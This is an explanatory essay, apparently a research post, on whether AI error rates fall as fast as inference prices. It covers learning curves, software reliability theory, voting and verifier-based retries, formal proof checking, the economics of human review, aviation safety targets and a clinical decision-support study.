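*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this law for a very simple learner that memorises every example and makes an error on anything new. The formula, including its constants, gives the following chances that the next request is new.

| Examples seen | s = 1.1 | s = 2 |
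|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 34% | 0.09% |
| 1 billion | 18% | 0.003% |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 0.00009% |

When s is 1.1, there are so many rare situations that one request in ten is still unfamiliar even after a trillion examples. The same reasoning applies to the little-known birthdays that pretrained models get wrong.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reports that researchers had already found the same power law outside neural networks, in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and much less on how the learner works, but also shows that other mechanisms produce the same curve, such as a mixture of skills that each improve exponentially at different speeds. A power law in a model's error rate is therefore consistent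 with the rare-case explanation but doesn't confirm it.

The explanation is weaker where a model can generalise. Neither Hutter's learner nor the one in Novikov's derivation can do this, but someone who has learned to add doesn't need to see every possible sum. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data built from layers of rules. When the rules are all equally common, the error rate stays high until there are enough examples to infer them, then drops steeply. This could help explain why errors have fallen faster in mathematics, which has general rules, than in factual recall.

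Developers can also choose their training examples instead of taking them in their natural proportions. According to Novikov, errors can fall exponentially if each chosen example removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. But developers can only look for rare cases they anticipate, and they may not think of the ones that matter.

### Faults that hardly ever cause failures

Some faults in conventional software very rarely cause failures. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM analysed faults in nine of the company's large software products. He estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures.

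Removing the rarest third of faults would therefore have made almost no difference to a typical customer. But rare faults matter more when many people use the same product. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine causes two failures a year across 10,000 machines. Similarly, a problem that affected one in 100 million requests would cause ten failures a day in a language model that handled a billion requests a day.

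Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996), worked out how much harm such faults can still do after a period of testing or use. Suppose a program starts with N faults and engineers fix each one perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining undetected after time t, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

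λ·e^(−λt)

Very common faults contribute little because engineers have almost certainly found them, and very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever matter. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), with e about 2.718. The expected failure rate for the whole program can't exceed N times that:

failure rate ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is about one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, it is one every 272 hours.

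This result is evidence against the idea that rare faults must make progress slow. The upper limit on the failure rate falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in use, an exponent of 1. Failure rates in real programmes have usually fallen more slowly, with exponents of around 0.3 to 0.5 for military equipment. If the number of faults were fixed and every repair were perfect, such a slow decline couldn't continue forever, because the failure rate would eventually exceed the limit.

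Language models don't meet those conditions. Users keep making new kinds of requests, so there is no fixed N, and retraining a model to remove one failure can cause others. The bound is more relevant to a narrow product, such as an agent that processes one company's refunds with a fixed set of tools. If its developer kept the model unchanged and corrected each failure in the surrounding software, errors could fall much faster than they do for a general assistant.

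### Does each nine take the same work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes progress in reliability as a "march of nines" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, with every nine taking the same amount of work. He says Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, though he is unsure of the number. That would mean errors fell 2.5- to 4-fold each year, more slowly than language model prices, which fall five- to tenfold a year.

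The Technium's *The March of Nines*, a blog post, calls the same rule "workplace folklore" and mentions a harsher version in which each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. The table compares both versions with a power law with an exponent of 0.5. It shows the total work or experience needed, relative to the amount for 90%.

| Success rate | Same work for each nine | Ten times the work for each nine | Power law, a = 0.5 |
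|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 111 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1,111 | 1,000,000 |

Even the harsher rule is optimistic by this standard, since it is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. With the exponents typical of military equipment, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the necessary test time by somewhere between 100 and 2,000.

Karpathy's rule and the power law can both be right, because the rule is about work and the power law is about experience. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and a company's cars collect ten times as much data each year for the same amount of engineering work. Each nine then takes two years of work. Falling computing costs could have the same effect for a language model, since a constant budget would buy more compute every year. Errors would then fall by a constant factor each year, but with an exponent below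 1, they would fall more slowly than the cost of computing. If data or compute stopped growing exponentially, each nine would take much longer than the one before.

The rule could also hold for tasks with a limited number of situations. If a task has m equally common situations, the error rate of Hutter's learner after n examples falls as e^(−n/m), and each additional nine takes about 2.3 × m more examples, regardless of how many nines it already has. Real tasks are never that uniform, but customer service is probably closer to this than web research is, which fits the faster progress that Rabanser and colleagues found on airline bookings.

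The data on language models don't show whether each nine takes the same work. In some tests, errors have fallen by a roughly steady factor each year, but the cost of running the record-setting models has risen several-fold a year, so equal time per nine doesn't mean equal work. Karpathy's figure is also a recollection from one project, not a measurement.

The Technium argues instead that doing more of the same never produces the next nine of reliability. For example, a web host that wants to go from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime needs new kinds of backup, monitoring and working practices. If that is generally true, the cost of a nine depends on how hard the next invention is, and no smooth curve will predict it well.

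Patel questioned whether self-driving is a good guide to language models, because much of the early work on driving went into basic perception, whereas language models already have a broad understanding of the world. Using one in a new field might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy accepted that software is far easier to change and spread than physical things, but he thought the models still had many gaps. He expects the slow march of nines mainly in work where failures do serious harm, including production software, where one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data.

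### Prices are easier to see than rare failures

Customers can see a price cut on the day a company announces it, but they need many tests to confirm a drop in an already low failure rate. If a new model halved the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a buyer would need to test each model on about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If it halved the rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the buyer would need about 23,000 tasks for each model.

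A company may gain few customers by improving an already low failure rate. It has a stronger incentive to cut prices or add abilities that people notice in a short trial, just as benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining encourage models to guess. This could slow progress on rare errors even if those errors weren't technically hard to fix. We can't infer the size of the effect from incentives alone.

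The incentive problem is smaller where testing is cheap. If a program can mark the results and each task costs one cent to run, 23,000 tests cost $230, and that figure falls as models get cheaper. If an expert has to mark each answer for $10, marking the same tests costs $230,000, and cheaper models hardly reduce the total. Large customers can also learn failure rates from their own records. A bank that processes a million documents a month will soon notice a failure rate of 0.2% if someone checks the results.

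People also tend to use better models for harder work, which can hide improvement. In the following example, a model's failure rate halves on both easy and hard tasks.

| | Share of tasks that are hard | Failures on easy tasks | Failures on hard tasks | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Newer model | 60% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% |

Users who move to harder work as models improve may see no drop in errors overall. This may explain why some people feel that models are as unreliable as ever, but it isn't evidence that errors on a given kind of task fall more slowly than cost. It could still slow progress on those errors indirectly, because if customers keep moving to harder work, developers have more reason to improve performance there than to remove the last few failures from work their models can already do.

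### Do deployed models learn from their failures?

Most deployed models don't learn from their failures the way equipment improves in a test-and-fix programme. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy lists the lack of continual learning among the main weaknesses of current agents, because a user can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember. A model's parameters normally stay the same after release, however many mistakes it makes, so its developer has to make any improvements.

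Failures are also harder to detect, trace and fix in a language model than in a machine. An aircraft's crew knows when a generator stops, but someone who receives a false date from a model may never find out. Engineers can often trace a broken part to one design defect, while a wrong answer may depend on millions of parameters and the exact wording of the question. Retraining a model to correct an error can change how it responds to unrelated requests, whereas replacing a defective part leaves most of the machine unchanged.

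Novikov's model shows why that last problem matters. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, a learner that can't yet handle it masters it with probability w, and one that can handle it forgets with probability u. The share of situations it can handle levels off at

w ÷ (w + u)

If mastering is ten times as likely as forgetting, success never rises above about 91%, however much experience the learner gains. Reaching 99% would require mastering to be 99 times as likely. GPT-5.6 showed this kind of forgetting when it failed on business workflows that GPT-5.5 had handled reliably. Developers can reduce it by recording past failures and testing every new version on them before release.

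Software around the model can also store corrections without retraining. A company could write down how its refund policy differs from the usual one and include the note with every request. Karpathy compares such text to working memory, and what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection, so a written note may be more dependable than a small amount of extra training. But someone still has to notice the failure and write the note.

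Language models also have an advantage over physical products, since one widely used model can encounter more situations in a day than a fleet of aircraft does in years. How much a developer learns from this use depends on whether failures are recorded. A coding agent's mistakes often cause tests to fail, and the developer can collect these failures automatically and use them in training. An invented fact in a report may leave no record of the error, so the developer might learn very little from even a billion such answers.

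## Can cheaper computing be spent on fewer errors?

Cheaper computing can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether a model's mistakes vary between attempts and whether there is a way to recognise a right answer. If the price of a call falls five- to tenfold in a year, a buyer can ask each question five to ten times for the same money. This removes most random mistakes but not the ones the model makes every time. Where an exact checker exists, as it does for mathematical proofs, repeated attempts can remove nearly every error of the kind the checker can detect.

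### Voting

The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask a question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and its errors are independent. A vote of three fails if all three answers are wrong or exactly two are:

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

If a model's errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers cuts its error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if half the errors come from questions the model always gets wrong, voting can't help with those questions, which make up 5% of the total. On the other 95%, the model is wrong 5.3% of the time, and voting cuts that to 0.8%. The overall error rate is then 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%.

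| Calls per question | Errors if all are independent | Errors if half come from questions the model always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Nine calls cost nine times as much as one, and by the faster estimates, prices fall by about that factor in a year. If errors were independent, spending one year's savings on extra calls would add two nines of reliability. In the other case, where errors are not independent, it would halve the errors, and spending later savings the same way would remove almost no more.

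Voting can also make results worse. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three answers is right 35% of the time, and the majority of a very large number of answers is almost always wrong. The floor on the error rate with voting is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, which may be larger than the share it always gets wrong.

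Agents seem to repeat many of their errors. GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of its runs on the Princeton group's 26 airline tasks. Assuming three runs per task, its published scores imply that it failed either five or seven of the tasks at least twice. A majority vote of the three runs would have failed on 19% or 27% of the tasks, so tripling the cost would at best have reduced failures slightly. Voting might help more with web research, where GPT-5.5's results varied more between runs.

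### When more calls cut errors exponentially

A fixed number of votes wastes calls on easy questions. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026), Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues worked out the best way to spend a budget on yes-or-no questions. Their "circuit" is a procedure that looks at the answers so far, then either stops or chooses which model to ask next. The best circuit minimises

error rate + λ × average cost

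where λ is the weight the buyer puts on cost. A buyer with a lower λ spends more and makes fewer errors.

The value of a call depends on how much better than a coin toss the model is on that particular prompt. If a model is right with probability a and a call costs c, its information rate is

I = (2a − 1) × ln(a/(1 − a)) ÷ c

Khalaf and colleagues' first theorem covers a single prompt. As average spending C on the prompt grows, the lowest achievable error falls roughly as e^(−I·C), where I is the highest information rate among the models. The table shows this for a model that costs one unit per call.

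| Accuracy of one call | Information rate | Average extra calls for another nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 28 |
| 51% | 0.0008 | 2,900 |

If each call is 90% accurate and the number of votes is fixed in advance, cutting the error rate tenfold takes about 4.5 more calls. The circuit needs fewer extra calls on average because it stops early when the answers agree.

The second theorem averages over many prompts. The average error still falls exponentially with average spending if the average of 1/I is finite. Since 1/I is proportional to the price of another nine on a given prompt, this means that the average price of another nine must be finite. It won't be if too many prompts are nearly uninformative, with every available model doing barely better than chance. To make this precise, suppose that for small r, the share of prompts with an information rate below r is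 roughly proportional to a power of r:

P(I ≤ r) ∝ r^α

The smaller α is, the more nearly uninformative prompts there are.

| α | How the average error falls with average spending C |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Exponentially in C |
| Exactly 1 | Exponentially in √C |
| Below 1 | As a power law, C^(−α/(1 − α)) |

Under a power law, errors can fall quickly or slowly, depending on α. When α is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so ten times the spending cuts errors by 90%. Buyers who spent all their savings on extra calls could then cut errors as fast as prices fell. When α is 0.2, ten times the spending cuts errors by only 44%.

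The value of α is 0.5 if prompts are spread evenly across accuracies just above 50%. Near 50% accuracy, the information rate is proportional to the square of the model's margin over chance, so the share of prompts with a rate below r is proportional to √r. With the same number of votes on every prompt, errors would fall only in inverse proportion to the square root of spending.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that buyers can call each model as often as they like and that repeated calls on the same prompt are independent. They also assume that a model is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and that it does no worse than chance on any prompt. The averaged result also requires that call prices have an upper limit and that, before the first call, almost every prompt has at least some minimum uncertainty about the right answer.

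The assumption about chance matters most here. A question that a model always gets wrong violates it, so the theorems don't cover the 5% floor in the voting example. Khalaf and colleagues prove that no circuit using a limited set of calls can beat the best guess based on all the answers together. If every model makes the same mistake and nothing else reveals it, spending more on those models won't help.

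They tested circuits on seven tasks:

- judging whether an agent's planned tool calls are correct
- classifying text as safe or unsafe
- answering reasoning questions
- making decisions in a set of decision tasks
- checking text against a physician's rubric
- predicting which answer people prefer
- detecting claims about causes in political text

For each task, they used labelled examples to estimate how accurate each model would be on a new prompt. The resulting circuits were more accurate than any single model and beat existing methods of choosing between models at nearly all budgets. On prompts where every recorded call was right, the circuits used 38 to 86% fewer calls than majority voting and came within 1.3% of its accuracy. When most but not all calls were right, spending the equivalent of one call to the most expensive model improved accuracy by 5 to 44% over a prediction made without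 calling any model.

These gains come from using a given budget better. If the budget grew, errors would fall at a rate that depends on α and on how often the models make the same mistake. Both could differ a lot between tasks.

Adding another model, however accurate, helps only if it supplies new information. On four of the tasks, two or three well-chosen models did as well as the full set. The paper also cites "Nine judges, two effective votes", work by Guneet Kohli on shared errors in panels of models acting as judges.

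### Choosing answers with an imperfect verifier

A verifier is a test, proof checker, person or model that judges whether an output is right. Using a verifier to choose among repeated attempts can reduce errors more than a majority vote, because only one attempt has to be right. If three attempts each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail 0.1% of the time, while a majority vote fails 2.8% of the time.

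But most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)·f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, a model that is right 90% of the time ends up with 98.9% of its accepted answers right, and a model that is right 30% of the time ends up with 81%. More attempts can't make the weaker model as reliable as a single answer from a model that is right 85% of the time.

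Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a limit to how much repeated attempts can improve a model's accuracy. They had models write many solutions to short programming problems, accepted those that passed the problems' original tests, and then checked the accepted solutions against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget.

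Some of the faulty programs worked only on ordinary inputs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Much of the gap came from problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would raise the limit.

More attempts can even do harm. The easy problems pass early, leaving the hard ones, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model faces 80 easy problems, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it gets right 5% of the time. The verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the model tries again whenever the verifier rejects an answer.

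| Attempt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 2.7 | 96% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 48% |

The threshold for accepting an answer is the same as for guessing on a factual test that penalizes mistakes. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer is worth accepting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The model in this example should therefore stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free.

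When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. It was larger for some other models, because their accepted answers got worse more slowly with more attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use a weak model at all. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, but the limit on useful attempts follows from the arithmetic and applies to newer models too.

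Good verifiers of security bugs can be scarce. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people. If the confirmation rate were the same for the other 21,119, about 1,900 of those would be false alarms, and cheaper computing wouldn't identify them.

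Automated tools help with crashes and memory errors, which a computer can detect as they happen. They rarely catch logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule its developers had in mind, such as who may see a file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of finding logic bugs with language models and found that the simplest worked best. But no general-purpose checker can confirm that a suspected logic bug is real.

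### Exact checking

Proof checkers, small programs that confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, are nearly perfect verifiers. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that hallucinations do little harm when a model writes proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. More attempts then produce more proofs without letting errors through.

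The largest example so far comes from Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that had historically required years of expert effort. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. The team turned each test into a statement covering every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude proved those statements.

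According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. They show that each program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. People could hardly have reviewed that much text, but they didn't need to because the core of the proof checker Rocq had checked it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

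The guarantee applies to a model of a computer running a single program on a RISC-V chip under a simplified version of Linux. It doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86, a much more widely used type of chip.

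A program that has been proved correct can still have errors in whatever the proof assumes. kirancodes.me describes how ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. If those runs were a random sample of ordinary use, the rate of such errors would be below about one in 35 million, at 95% confidence. But the tests did find two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

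*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. A checker can confirm a proof, but people still have to judge whether the statement proved is the right one and whether the model of the machine is accurate. For the same reason, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

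Sometimes the statement to be proved is short. For example, category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a payment system accepts can cover its own fees. But nobody has a formal definition of a correct user interface or legal letter, so a proof checker can't verify one.

Where exact checking is possible, reliability can improve as fast as prices fall. The newsletter *can we secure ai with formal methods* (2025) reports that language models' success rate at verifying programs in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The failure rate therefore fell eightfold, which is in the middle of the range for price declines. Most of the remaining failures should also be visible, because the checker rejects the proof. The gain may not carry over to harder settings. When models had to write the program as well as the proof,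 they succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a proof tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

### How far cheaper retries can go

Even with a perfect and free verifier, retrying becomes expensive on long tasks. Take an agent with a constant half-life h, so that its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). If attempts are independent, it needs 2^(t/h) of them on average. Suppose that each attempt costs c per hour of task length and that a person would charge w per hour to do the task. The agent is cheaper as long as

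c·t·2^(t/h) ≤ w·t

Dividing by c·t and taking logarithms gives the longest task for which it is worth using:

t = h·log₂(w/c)

If attempts become ten times cheaper, t grows by h·log₂10, or about 3.3h, wherever it started.

For example, suppose the half-life is 12 hours, a person charges $100 an hour and an attempt by the agent costs $1 per hour of task length. The agent is worth using for tasks of up to about 80 hours, which take 100 attempts on average. Cutting the agent's price to 10 cents raises the limit to about 120 hours, at which a task takes 1,000 attempts on average. Doubling the half-life at the original price would raise the limit to about 160 hours. The limit grows in proportion to the half-life, but each tenfold price cut adds only about 40 hours in this example.

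Assuming a constant half-life probably understates how much retries help, because agents' measured success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than that assumption predicts. With the Weibull curve and a shape parameter of 0.6, the same price cut raises the limit from 23 to 46 half-lives, a gain of about 23 half-lives instead of 3.3.

But that calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and agents often get the same result every time they try a task. METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours split about evenly into those GPT-5 always completed, those it never completed and those it sometimes completed. If it succeeded half the time on the last group, one attempt at each task would succeed about 50% of the time. Unlimited retries with perfect checking would raise that to about 67%, so the failure rate would fall only 1.5-fold, however cheap attempts became.

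Checking also has to be quick. If a person has to review every attempt, and each review takes a tenth as long as doing the task, then under the half-life model even free attempts are worthwhile only for tasks of up to 3.3 hours.

Checking and retrying a long task in pieces takes much less computing than retrying the whole task. A task ten half-lives long takes 1,024 attempts on average. If it splits into ten equal pieces and a verifier can check each one, each piece takes two attempts on average, and the total computing falls about 500-fold. The computing required then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

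Mathematics suits this approach because a long proof consists of smaller results that a program can check separately. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate results. If each result had carried even a 0.1% independent chance of an undetected error, the whole proof would almost certainly have been wrong. But the proof checker Lean could reject any faulty step, so Claude only had to try again when it made a mistake.

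## What does a slower fall in errors mean for high-stakes use?

In high-stakes work, mistakes can cost far more than running the model, so cheaper inference saves little. If errors fall more slowly than prices, users also have to decide how long to keep paying people to check the results. That depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often people doing the same work make mistakes. In some clinics, human error is common enough that waiting for a near-perfect model could also do harm.

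### What a mistake costs

The cost of handling a case with a language model has three parts:

total cost = inference + review + (probability of an uncaught error × loss per error)

Suppose nobody reviews the results and each error costs $500. Suppose also that the cost of inference falls from 50 cents to 5 cents a case, while the error rate falls from 2% to 1%.

| | Inference | Expected loss from errors | Total | Share due to errors |
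|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $0.50 | $10.00 | $10.50 | 95% |
| After | $0.05 | $5.00 | $5.05 | 99% |

The total cost halves, and more than 90% of the saving comes from the lower error rate, even though the price of inference fell tenfold and errors only twofold. Making inference free would save only another 1%. A model with half the new error rate would be worth up to $2.50 more per case, 50 times the new price of inference.

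In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a similar model that also prices delays and abstentions. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If each minute of delay cost $10, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake. They advise companies that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available.

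The loss per error is the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of claims involve a real error, and that 1% of diagnoses are wrong. That is one valid claim for every 1,500 errors. At $500,000 a claim, the average error costs $333, though elsewhere they round this up to about $1,000.

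This is the cost to the doctor or insurer, and the harm to patients could be much greater. If the average error did $5,000 of harm, malpractice claims would recover less than 7% of it. A clinic that considered only its own costs would then spend too little on preventing errors.

### When review pays

If a review costs v per case and catches a share d of the errors, it is worth paying for when

v < d × error rate × loss per error

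This condition doesn't include the price of inference. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and the other figures stay the same.

| | Total without review | Total with review | Uncaught errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.50 | $7.50 | 0.4% |
| After | $5.05 | $6.05 | 0.2% |

Review saves more than it costs at first, but not once the model makes half as many mistakes. A company that drops review at that point will cut its costs from $7.50 to $5.05 a case, but the share of cases with an uncaught error will rise from 0.4% to 1%, so customers would see 2.5 times as many mistakes as before.

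Review remains worthwhile for much longer when each error costs more. If an error costs $50,000, the same review is worth its price until the error rate drops below about 1 in 8,000. Until then, the price of review limits how cheap the service can become. In the table, the cost of a reviewed case falls by only 19% while inference gets 90% cheaper.

Reviewing only the suspicious cases costs less. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), which uses language models to look for errors in radiology reports, includes a radiologist's fee for every report the system flags, whether or not it contains an error. Suppose a checker flags 50 of 1,000 cases, and those 50 contain eight of the ten errors. Reviewing them costs $250 instead of $5,000. If the reviewer again catches 80% of the errors in those cases, the total comes to about $2.10 a case, plus the cost of running the checker. This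 works only if the checker can identify which cases are likely to be wrong, and agents' own confidence is still a poor guide on some tasks.

### Targets for dangerous failures

Aviation regulators set acceptable failure rates according to the harm a failure could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these limits as guidelines for large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

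| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Slightly lower safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Much lower safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each one to happen no more than once in a billion hours.

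The international standard IEC 61508 sets a similar scale for industrial safety systems. At its highest level, a system that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The second limit is easier to compare with a language model's error rate per case. A model that made dangerous errors in 1% of cases would need a 100-fold improvement to meet that limit. This would take 6.6 years if errors halved every year, but less than three if they fell fivefold a year, as prices do.

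The model alone wouldn't have to meet a strict reliability target if other safeguards caught its mistakes. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so aircraft rely on several safeguards that very rarely fail together. If a model fails in 1% of cases and an independent check misses 1% of those failures, one case in 10,000 goes wrong. But if the check tends to fail on the same difficult cases as the model, the combined failure rate could be many times higher.

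The FAA also warns that a calculated probability is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use "development assurance", which means writing down everything the system must do and checking the design against those requirements. This would be hard for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can write down what it should do for every request.

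### Proving that failures are rare

To show that a failure rate is below p, a tester can run n independent cases and look for failures. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases fail. If one case fails, the tester needs about 474,000 cases in total. Showing that a system meets the top industrial safety level for continuous operation takes about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure.

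The test cases also have to resemble future use, and someone has to recognise the failures. Having experts mark 300,000 cases at $10 each would cost $3 million. If the experts miss half the failures, finding none in those cases shows only that the failure rate is below 2 in 100,000.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli make the classic argument that testing can't establish the reliability of the most critical software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

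Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing bugs as they were found could shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from one program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They extended that trend and estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

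This argument is much weaker for a language model that handles separate cases. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, so a low failure rate per hour requires an even lower one per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a language model at once. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 cases is therefore feasible where marking is cheap, but testing for one failure in a billion hours of continuous operation is still not feasible.

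Other specialists disagree about how much testing can prove. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one useful case, but accepts that it won't always be practical.

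### What a new version does to the evidence

Butler and Finelli treat every repaired program as a new program. By the same logic, a record of 300,000 cases without a failure applies only to the version of the model that handled them. If a developer replaced its model every four months, a user would need to test 2,500 cases a day to build up that record before each replacement.

Some of the old evidence can still be useful. If experts have confirmed the old model's answers on all 300,000 cases and the new model answers 1% of them differently, the experts need to check only those 3,000 new answers, because the rest match confirmed ones. Comparing the two models' answers is easy for a yes-or-no decision but harder for a treatment plan, which can be worded in many ways.

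The saved cases will also become less representative as the work changes. A developer who keeps tuning models on them could produce a version that does well on those cases and worse on new ones. The simplest alternative is to keep using the tested version, but users then miss later improvements, and they miss more when error rates are falling faster.

### Evidence from medicine

The largest studies of language models in live medical care come from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians judged the quality of visits from their records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment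 errors.

Human error was common in these clinics. The study reports one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's best model when the study came out. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

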